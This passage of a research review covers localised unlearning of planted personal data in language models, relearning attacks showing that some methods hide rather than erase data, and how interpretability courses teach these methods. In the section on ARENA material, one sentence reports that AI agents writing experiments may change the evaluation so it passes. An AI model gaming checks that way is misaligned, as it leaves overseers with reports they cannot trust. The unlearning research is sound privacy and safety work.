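The researchers split the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights. The maskable weights are all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers (which rescale the residual stream) and the last two transformer blocks. The researchers then continued training on a mixture of ordinary text, documents about the profiles, and questions and answers about them. Ordinary text could change every weight. When a text was about someone in group 3, they set the gradient to zero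 outside group 3's weights, so the text could change only those weights.

When each group had a smaller share of the weights, 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough of the data to be useful.

Next, the researchers taught the models to answer questions about personal data, using 150 of the profiles. They trained only the last two blocks, so this step didn't alter the weights that held the planted data. From the other 1,050 profiles, they kept those whose details they could extract. For each kind of detail, they chose 200 of these profiles for the evaluation. They put 100 from three of the groups in the forget set and 100 from the other three in the retain set, so the data to be forgotten was in different weights from the data to be retained.

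Planting the data did little harm to the models' general abilities, and their accuracy on four standard tests stayed close to that of the original models. The largest difference was about 4 points, for the 7B model on the easy ARC questions, and the hard ARC questions showed the opposite trend. Confining the data to known weights made it harder to memorise. Models trained without masks revealed more of it. The 7B model memorised more than the 1B model, and birth cities were the hardest detail for both to memorise.

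The researchers also tested whether masked training had made the masked weights recognisable. They trained a classifier to identify these weights, and its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. An unlearning method is therefore unlikely to find the planted weights just by looking for unusual values.

### Localisation precision

To measure how well a method targets the planted weights, Boglioni and colleagues give every weight a score. The simplest is the size of its change during unlearning. Another is how far unlearning has returned the weight to its value before planting:

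reversal = (|change during planting| − |final value − value before planting|) / |change during planting|

If a weight rises from 0.10 to 0.14 during planting and falls to 0.11 during unlearning, its score is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75. A third kind of score subtracts the changes that the same method makes in a model without data planted in those weights, and a fourth combines the others.

*Localisation precision* is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's masks has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside them, with ties counting as half. For example, if two planted weights change by 5 and 2, and three others change by 0, 1 and 3, the planted weight has the larger change in five of the six pairs, so precision is 0.83. A method that always changes planted weights more than others has a precision of 1, and one that changes neither group more than the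 other has a precision of 0.5. The researchers report whichever kind of score gives a method its highest precision.

A method that changed every weight in the model by the same amount would score a precision of 0.5, even though it changed all the planted weights. A precision of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a method left those weights alone.

### Four methods on the planted data

The researchers compared three existing methods with one that used the masks.

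- AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME. It rewrites MLP output matrices in several early layers and restricts the change so that it should not affect facts the model must keep.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the forget and retain sets call for different changes, and updates only those.
- SimNPO can update the whole model. It makes the unwanted answers less probable and pushes less as they become rarer. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranked it first of eight unlearning methods, with reservations about the ranking procedure.
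- OracleGrad is the comparison method. It trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set, but changes only the weights in the forget set's masks.

The table shows the results when the answers in the forget set were email addresses and those in the retain set were another kind of detail. Each cell lists the 1B model first and the 7B model second. The second and third columns show the percentage of answer tokens the model got right.

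| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU | Localisation precision | Addresses recovered by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63 / 37 | 59 / 69 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 | Many |
| MemFlex | 37 / 2 | 98 / 100 | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 | Many |
| SimNPO | 18 / 10 | 100 / 100 | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 | Some |
| OracleGrad | 2 / 2 | 100 / 100 | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 | Fewest |

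OracleGrad has high precision by design, since it can't change anything outside the masks. Its precision may fall short of 1 because some planted weights did not change. If 17% of them stayed the same and tied with the weights outside the masks, precision would be 0.83 + 0.17/2, or 0.915.

No existing method scored above 0.516 for any kind of detail in either model, yet some did very well on the usual measure of forgetting. For birth cities in the 1B model, MemFlex reduced the share of correct tokens to 0.0%, the same as OracleGrad, with a precision of 0.501. A method can therefore achieve a good result on the model's outputs without specifically targeting the place where the data is stored.

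SimNPO looks slightly better on email addresses, the main example, than it does overall. Across the four kinds of detail and two models, MemFlex left fewer correct tokens in the forget set than SimNPO in six of eight cases. SimNPO also lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail removed, which would rule it out for most uses. MemFlex had a different drawback. When it removed email addresses from the 1B model, 98% of the tokens in the retain set's answers, which concerned another kind of detail, were still correct. But the average probability of the full correct answer in that set was only 1.7%, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad.

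The precision test disadvantages methods that choose whole parts of the network, because the masks are scattered at random. Any large part contains roughly the same share of planted weights as the rest, so choosing the part well can't raise precision much. Boglioni and colleagues also measured AlphaEdit's and MemFlex's precision only within the parts each method could change, but it was no higher. In early trials, they used masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorised about as well. A test with those masks would be fairer to component-level methods.

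The evaluation is also easier than it may seem, because the forget and retain sets always ask for different kinds of detail. They were set up this way because some methods did poorly when both sets asked for the same kind. A model can therefore pass by no longer giving *anyone's* email address, as long as it still gives the other detail, which would be a poor way to honour one person's request for removal. The oracle can pass in the same way.

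### Erasure or concealment

Deeb and Roger's experiments showed that an unlearning method may only hide a fact it seems to erase from the weights. Hong and colleagues argue for inspecting the weights because one can't tell from behaviour alone whether a fact was erased or hidden.

Boglioni and colleagues looked for concealment with an attack similar to the relearning test. They retrained each unlearned model on a small set of memorised personal data from outside the forget and retain sets. They then prompted the model 200 times for each of the 100 people in the forget set, and counted a person's data as leaked if it appeared in even one response.

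After MemFlex, the models leaked a large share of the email addresses. For the 7B model, where unlearning had seemed almost perfect, this is good evidence that MemFlex concealed addresses rather than erasing them. The leaks after AlphaEdit are much weaker evidence of concealment, because AlphaEdit had not removed the addresses from the model's answers.

OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, which Boglioni and colleagues take as a sign that precise unlearning erases data instead of hiding it. But low precision didn't always go with weak resistance. SimNPO, with precision barely above chance, was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. The 7B model generally leaked much less than the 1B model, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had lost more of the data or the attack was too weak for it.

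The people whose data leaked after SimNPO and OracleGrad were largely the same, and for licence numbers they were identical. These sets were small, but the overlap suggests that some profiles are hard to remove whichever method is used, even when it updates only the right weights.

### Was it the right weights, or only fewer weights?

OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its training objective and its access to the masks. It also changes only 15% of the maskable weights, which alone might explain why the model kept its other abilities. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that keeping weight changes small is an efficient way to preserve a model's usefulness during unlearning.

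A researcher could separate these explanations by running the same gradient method with the correct mask, with a random mask of the same size, and with no mask. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses this design to study class unlearning in an image classifier. Its masks select the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, and, as its title indicates, it concludes that selecting those weights doesn't explain the unlearning. The LACUNA comparison includes only the first of the three runs, so it shows that a simple method can do well when it updates the right weights, but not that the same method would do worse if it updated others.

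### Planted and natural storage

Even with a complete set of controls, the results would apply directly only to data stored the way it is in these models. Putting data in a random 5% of the weights, spread over nearly every layer, is convenient because it requires no theory of where models store things. But there is little reason to think that ordinary training would store data this way.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorised paragraph as distributed over many triggers in the text and entangled with the model's general language ability. If so, there may be no set of weights that holds only that paragraph. Some skills, by contrast, depend heavily on a few whole attention heads, such as the five mathematics heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, but these heads still need the rest of the network to perform the skill.

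The profiles also received more training than a private person's data normally would. The documents and questions about the 1,200 profiles came to 3.4 billion tokens, or about 2.8 million per profile. An email address that appeared on a few web pages might be stored more weakly or differently.

Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store data in a very localised way. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start. Models trained this way would resemble the test models, whose data is also planted in chosen weights.

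### When another region works as well

Lee and colleagues had also planted facts in known weights, a year earlier, and their experiment includes the same-size control. It concerns the second half of each MLP layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The coefficients m depend on the input, and the *value vectors* v are rows of the weight matrix. Earlier researchers had proposed that value vectors store facts.

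First, Lee and colleagues tested localisation methods that others had proposed, including MemFlex. They used each method to select 10% of the value vectors, unlearned facts by changing only those, and compared the results with those from changing a random 10%. The random selection did at least as well as every method. This could mean that the methods select the wrong vectors, or that there is no right set to find.

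To decide between these explanations, they planted the facts themselves:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, with every weight free to change.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set by changing only those.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either the planted vectors or a different random 10%.

The facts came from TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, and a tenth of them were in the forget set. Lee and colleagues measured how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest. They then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in various proportions and plotted forgetting against retention. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off.

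| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B: planted | Llama-3.1-8B: elsewhere | OLMo-2-7B: planted | OLMo-2-7B: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO (lowers the answer's probability) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO (teaches "I don't know" instead) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU (disturbs activations) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

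The planted region did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. No gap was larger than 0.007, and none was statistically significant. Five random seeds can't prove that the two regions are equivalent, but any advantage of the planted region on this measure must be small. A repeat with synthetic personal data gave 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 elsewhere, and this difference was not significant either.

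Training on the model's final answers may be too indirect to make use of the correct location. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each region to make every MLP layer's output match the output of the step 1 model, which had never seen the forget set. The other region could match these outputs about as well as the planted one.

This is less surprising given that the layer's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. Suppose two value vectors are active on a question, v₁ with a coefficient of 1 and v₂ with a coefficient of 0.5. The fact was planted by changing v₁ from (0, 0) to (0, 3), and v₂ is (2, 0). The layer's output is (1, 3), and without the fact it would be (1, 0). Resetting v₁ gives (1, 0), but so does leaving v₁ alone and changing v₂ to (2, −6). If a rewording then lowers the coefficient of v₂ to 0.1, the first repair gives (0.2, 0) and the second gives (0.2, 2.4), so most of the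 fact returns because the second repair only concealed it.

### How far the two studies conflict

The LACUNA results largely agree with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can appear to forget data equally well when unlearning changes weights other than those that store it. In the LACUNA models, SimNPO and MemFlex often suppressed the data while changing the planted weights hardly more than others. Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed far from a fact's trace is also consistent with this.

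Boglioni and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues only for the result that unlearning success doesn't depend on which weights localisation techniques select. Lee and colleagues' experiment with planted facts is a stronger challenge, because the facts' location was known. It suggests that OracleGrad's gradient method, restricted to a random mask, might score nearly as well on the forget and retain sets.

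It might not, for two reasons. First, every weight in Lee and colleagues' models had helped to learn the retain set, so both regions held some of the knowledge that had to survive. In the LACUNA models, the retained personal data is in separate weights that the oracle can't change, whereas a random mask would include some of them. LACUNA is therefore a more favourable setting for localisation, though perhaps a less realistic one. Second, Lee and colleagues' planted weights were whole value vectors in the MLP layers, whereas LACUNA's are single weights in both MLP and attention layers.

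The studies differ most on erasure, but they don't contradict each other there, because Lee and colleagues didn't try to bring the facts back. Targeting the right region could be no better at making a model stop giving an answer and still be much better at making the removal last. The email results suggest this, but the phone and licence number results don't. Boglioni and colleagues have released their models and masks, so other researchers can run the missing comparison by applying OracleGrad's training objective to a random mask of the same size and then repeating the retraining attack.

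## How advanced interpretability courses teach the three methods

Three American universities taught these methods in spring 2026. Stanford offered CS 221M, a course on mechanistic interpretability, for the first time. Geiger was one of the instructors, and the course received more than 200 applications. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) was a weekly reading group for graduate students. Northeastern University (2026) ran Neural Mechanics, a research course where small teams aimed to write publishable papers. Outside the universities, ARENA trains people for technical work on AI safety in a five-week programme, and anyone can use its exercises.

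| Course | Stated prerequisites | Order of the main topics | Main work | How staff judge causal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | None | Input attribution, probes, steering, causal abstraction, mediation, choice of prompt pairs, DAS | Reimplementing one key experiment from a paper | Did the students replicate a key figure, and could classmates follow the explanation? |
| UC Berkeley | None | Patching and fact editing, steering, unlearning, causal scrubbing, causal abstraction, sparse autoencoders | Reading and discussing papers | Discussion only, with no graded work listed |
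| Northeastern | Linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python, PyTorch | Steering, evaluation, geometry of representations, patching, probes, attribution, circuits | A team research paper on one concept | Rigour, whether the result is positive or negative |
| ARENA (2026 exercises) | Building a transformer from scratch (recommended) | Probes, attribution graphs, then case studies of misaligned behaviour | Coding exercises of one to two days each | Tests of the code, and some tasks on diagnosing failed experiments |

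These courses are much more demanding than an introduction such as BlueDot's *Unit 6*, which has about two hours of reading. In that unit, ARENA's exercises and the papers on fact editing and causal scrubbing are optional.

### Mediation or abstraction first

Stanford taught the theory of causal abstraction one session before mediation. Geiger had used the opposite order in a lecture the previous autumn, which is available in Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*. Starting with mediation is probably easier for beginners, because they can patch a component before they have an algorithm to compare it with.

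Berkeley's group read Meng and colleagues' paper on locating facts in the same week as Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to patching. The two pair well because the guide helps students judge how much the paper's evidence shows. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction followed in weeks 10 and 11.

Northeastern covered patching in week 5 and circuits in week 8, but scheduled no session on causal abstraction. Teams applied each new method to a concept of their own, and the staff told them to concentrate their probes on the layers identified by patching. This saves time, but if a team probes only those layers, finding the concept there is weak evidence that probing and patching agree.

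ARENA leaves out causal tracing. *How ARENA course material gets made* gives one reason for this: the idea has been influential but is no longer a very active area of research.

### Choosing pairs of prompts

Stanford's most useful lesson on judging causal claims is probably *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*, which gives three criteria for choosing a good pair of base and source inputs. The two inputs should give the tested variable different values, swapping that variable should change the algorithm's answer, and swapping a different variable should not lead to the same answer.

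Students apply the criteria to comparing two pairs of objects. E is true if the first pair matches, F is true if the second pair matches, and the answer is true if E and F are equal. The base input is (1, 1, 2, 3), so E is true, F is false and the answer is false. The first source input below comes from the lecture, and the second was added for comparison.

| Source | E and F | Source's own answer | Base's answer after swapping E | Base's answer after swapping F |
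|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 8, 13, 21) | False, false | True | True | False |
| (5, 8, 13, 13) | False, true | False | True | True |

With the first source, an answer of "true" means that the copied activations can't hold only F, but they could hold the source's final answer, which is also "true". The second source's final answer is "false", which rules out that possibility, but with this source, swapping F gives the same result as swapping E.

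No single pair can rule out both alternatives, so students need two kinds. If the base and source have the same F but different E, their answers must differ, so copying the source's answer has the same effect as swapping E. If F also differs, swapping F has the same effect as swapping E, because either swap reverses the answer. In the exercise, students compare random pairs, pairs with different E, and pairs with different E but the same F. The third set is the most selective, but a high IIA on it alone doesn't show that the network holds E rather than the final answer.

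Another of the lecture's examples avoids this problem. The base is "Alice and Bob went to the library. Bob gave a book to", and the source swaps the first two names. The right answer to both is "Alice". If the network tracks the position where Bob first appeared, copying that position from the source should make it answer "Bob", which is not the answer to either prompt.

One swap can also separate more than two hypotheses. Suppose that in the base, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam and Pete loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, with the same question. The network might find the answer by Ann's position in the list, by her name, or by a direct pointer to the loved object. Copying the source's second position into the base gives "jam", copying the name "Ann" gives "ale", and copying a pointer to "pie" gives "pie".

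### What students get credit for

Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* bases 75% of the grade on the final project and the rest on participation. Students pick a paper from the past five years and explain one key experiment in a notebook, or in code with a short report. The *CS 221M Final Project Description* links to three existing tutorials that would each have received full credit. Each group has a researcher as its mentor and must have code that recreates a figure by week 7.

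Replication assignments reward careful reading and working code, but students can earn full marks without testing the paper's conclusion. For example, a group could replicate Meng and colleagues' causal-tracing plot perfectly and still wrongly conclude that it shows which weights to edit. Requiring one extra control experiment would help, though it would make a ten-week course harder.

Northeastern University's approach is better suited to causal claims. Its *Week 0* defines success as rigorous investigation and tells students that carefully validated negative results are publishable. The week on circuits includes warnings about overfitting to one dataset and missing redundant heads.

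However, some of the teaching material contains mistakes that students need to learn to spot. Northeastern University's *Week 5* gives the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but it defines the indirect effect as PIE, so the sum is correct only when there is no interaction. The same tutorial concludes that facts are in MLP layers and that attention heads hold the links between people and their attributes. Hase and colleagues' editing results suggest that causal tracing alone can't establish where facts are stored, but their paper is not among the week's three required readings.

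Northeastern University's *Week 8* correctly defines path patching as replacing one component's contribution to another's input, but its step-by-step instructions leave out a step. They put the sender's clean output in the residual stream, let the receiver read it, and then continue the run without restoring the stream. A student who follows them literally will also send the clean value to every later component, so the result will include effects through other paths. In the class exercise on puns, the "path patching test" replaces the outputs of five whole heads, which is ordinary activation patching.

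*New ARENA material* describes a different approach, in which exercises come with tests that check whether a student's functions behave as expected. Passing these tests shows that the code works, but not that the student has drawn the right conclusion from it. The material therefore also includes exercises on how research can go wrong. In one, students have to find a mechanistic explanation for why a steering experiment failed. The post argues that this kind of scepticism matters more now that AI agents can quickly write a plausible first version of an experiment but may later change the evaluation to make it pass.

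### Unlearning is mostly missing

None of the four programmes lists mechanistic unlearning by name. Berkeley comes closest, with a week on machine unlearning in general. The reading for that week is TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. TOFU tests whether a model behaves as if it had never learned the facts, but it doesn't involve finding the weights that store them. The group had read about locating and editing facts three weeks earlier, so it could have connected the two topics in discussion.

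Neither Stanford's nor Northeastern's schedule has a session on unlearning. Northeastern's introductory outline lists model editing for weeks 9 and 10, but the course schedule assigns those weeks to training dynamics, related topics and a workshop. None of ARENA's eight new exercise sets is about unlearning. Bau Lab's class handbook, *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, includes a student project on removing personal information from language models, though the project's title doesn't mention choosing weights by their mechanism.

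Students can learn to patch from several courses, but they have to learn mechanistic unlearning mainly from research papers. This may be because the method is newer, or because researchers still disagree about whether choosing the right weights helps.

### Software for each method

Patching requires software that can read and replace activations while a model is running. TransformerLens does this with hooks, which are functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point. Its *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses them to try to replicate the analysis of the indirect-object circuit. With NNsight, students write the changes inside the block of code that runs the model. All three of Stanford's example projects are NNsight tutorials.

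Either library can handle path patching, but students have to program the separate runs and decide what to freeze. Northeastern provides notebooks for automatic methods, including EAP-IG and Anthropic's circuit tracer, which builds attribution graphs. ARENA's students write their own code to calculate and prune an attribution graph before they use the circuit-tracer library. That takes longer, but they learn which approximations the graph depends on.

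Students can run DAS with pyvene, a library for interventions on PyTorch models that includes trainable rotations. They still have to write the high-level algorithm and choose the pairs of inputs.

CircuitKIT combines more steps of the process in one library. Seth and colleagues built it on TransformerLens and included 13 methods for finding circuits, six of which they have tested on several families of models. Users can find a circuit and run six kinds of test on it with four lines of code. Most methods need matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which few datasets contain, so the library can also make the corrupted prompts from a user's own table of questions and answers.

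A beginner should probably not start with CircuitKIT, because those four lines hide choices, such as the ablation method, that can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. It also scores components or neurons instead of connections, so it can't replace path patching in an exercise about paths. It is more useful later, when students want to compare several methods.

Mechanistic unlearning needs little software beyond ordinary fine-tuning code that sets the gradient to zero outside the chosen weights. CircuitKIT can help with this for some model families, because it records which weight matrices belong to each component. Students would have to write the relearning test themselves.

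### A possible sequence of four exercises

The sequence below is inferred from the course materials and the experiments covered earlier. No known evidence shows that students learn more from this order than from another. Northeastern invited its students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but no results are known. The 29 participants in an early 2026 round of ARENA rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, which doesn't measure what they learned. ARENA also evaluates participants' skills, but an evaluation of the whole programme couldn't isolate the effect of exercise order.

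**1. Patching a component in both directions.** Students should already be able to run a transformer in Python, read its logits and save an activation. They can warm up with an example from Stanford's *Causal Mediation Analysis*, in which they copy activations from "The Tokyo Tower is in the country of" into the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". The example measures how far the log probability of "France" falls relative to that of "Japan". Students should also record the two log probabilities separately, because the difference can fall without "Japan" becoming any more likely.

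The lecture then combines two swaps. Students take the landmark from the Tokyo prompt and the request for a city from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If both swaps work, the model should answer "Tokyo", although the answers to the two source prompts are "Japan" and "Paris".

The main task is to noise and denoise all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object prompts. Students should find, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues did, that head 9.9 has a large effect when denoised and a small one when noised, while head 8.6 shows the reverse. They should not conclude from a small effect in one direction that a head is unimportant.

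**2. Patch a path.** Students need to have done the first exercise and to understand the residual stream as a sum, along with a head's queries, keys and values. Before using GPT-2, they should run their code on the two-layer network from the section on single paths and check the results against the four effects worked out there. A mistake such as forgetting to restore the stream will show up immediately.

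They can then patch the connections from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 to the name movers' queries. If the code is right, the name movers should attend more to the first "John", and the logit difference should fall. Students using Northeastern's tutorial should ignore its claim that earlier heads direct the name movers through their *keys*, since Wang and colleagues traced this effect through the queries.

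This exercise should teach students not to mistake a set of important paths for the complete mechanism. Wang and colleagues' circuit was fairly faithful in their own test. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, by one of the same authors, reports a later test using causal scrubbing. The logit difference fell to 1.854, about half of the original, even though the test left every MLP on the circuit's paths intact. The result also varied greatly between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.127. This test was stricter because it allowed only the circuit's specified routes through each head's queries, keys and values at particular positions.

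**3. Learning an alignment, then repeating it on an untrained network.** Students need to know how to train a model by gradient descent and how to write an algorithm with explicit intermediate values. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives a simple example to work by hand, in which an algorithm adds three numbers by first calculating S1, the sum of the first two. On (1, 3, 5), S1 is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S1 is 9. Replacing S1 in the first calculation with the value from the second gives 9 + 5 = 14.

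Students can then train a small network to compare two pairs of objects, and use DAS to look for the result of each comparison. They should try to reproduce the perfect IIA that Geiger and colleagues found in the first layer. Next, they should replace DAS's rotation with a flexible map and repeat the search on a network with random weights. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that IIA can be well above chance even in such a network.

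A high IIA doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the algorithm. Students should use the same test pairs throughout and include both kinds of source from the table above, so that a change in the score doesn't come from easier pairs. For further practice, they can use Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, where they have to propose the algorithm themselves for small trained networks, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

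**4. Edit located weights and try to bring the facts back.** By this stage, students should be able to fine-tune only selected weights and split facts into training and test sets. They can start with facts whose location they know by repeating Deeb and Roger's experiment, in which the first half of a model's layers stores birth years and the second half learns to mask them. Accuracy should fall sharply after the unlearning, and retraining on some of the facts should bring back most of the others.

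Students can then try editing facts about which sport each athlete plays, where the storage location is unknown. They should compare edits to the early MLP layers with edits to layers chosen by causal tracing and to an equally large random set of weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each. After each edit, they should ask the model for the sport in a multiple-choice format and run a relearning test. The relearning test should retrain the model on some athletes from all three sports, so that it doesn't simply learn to give one answer for everyone.

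The birth-year experiment shows students that a model may still hold a fact after it stops giving the answer. The comparison with random weights helps them avoid treating a successful edit as proof that the edited weights stored the fact.
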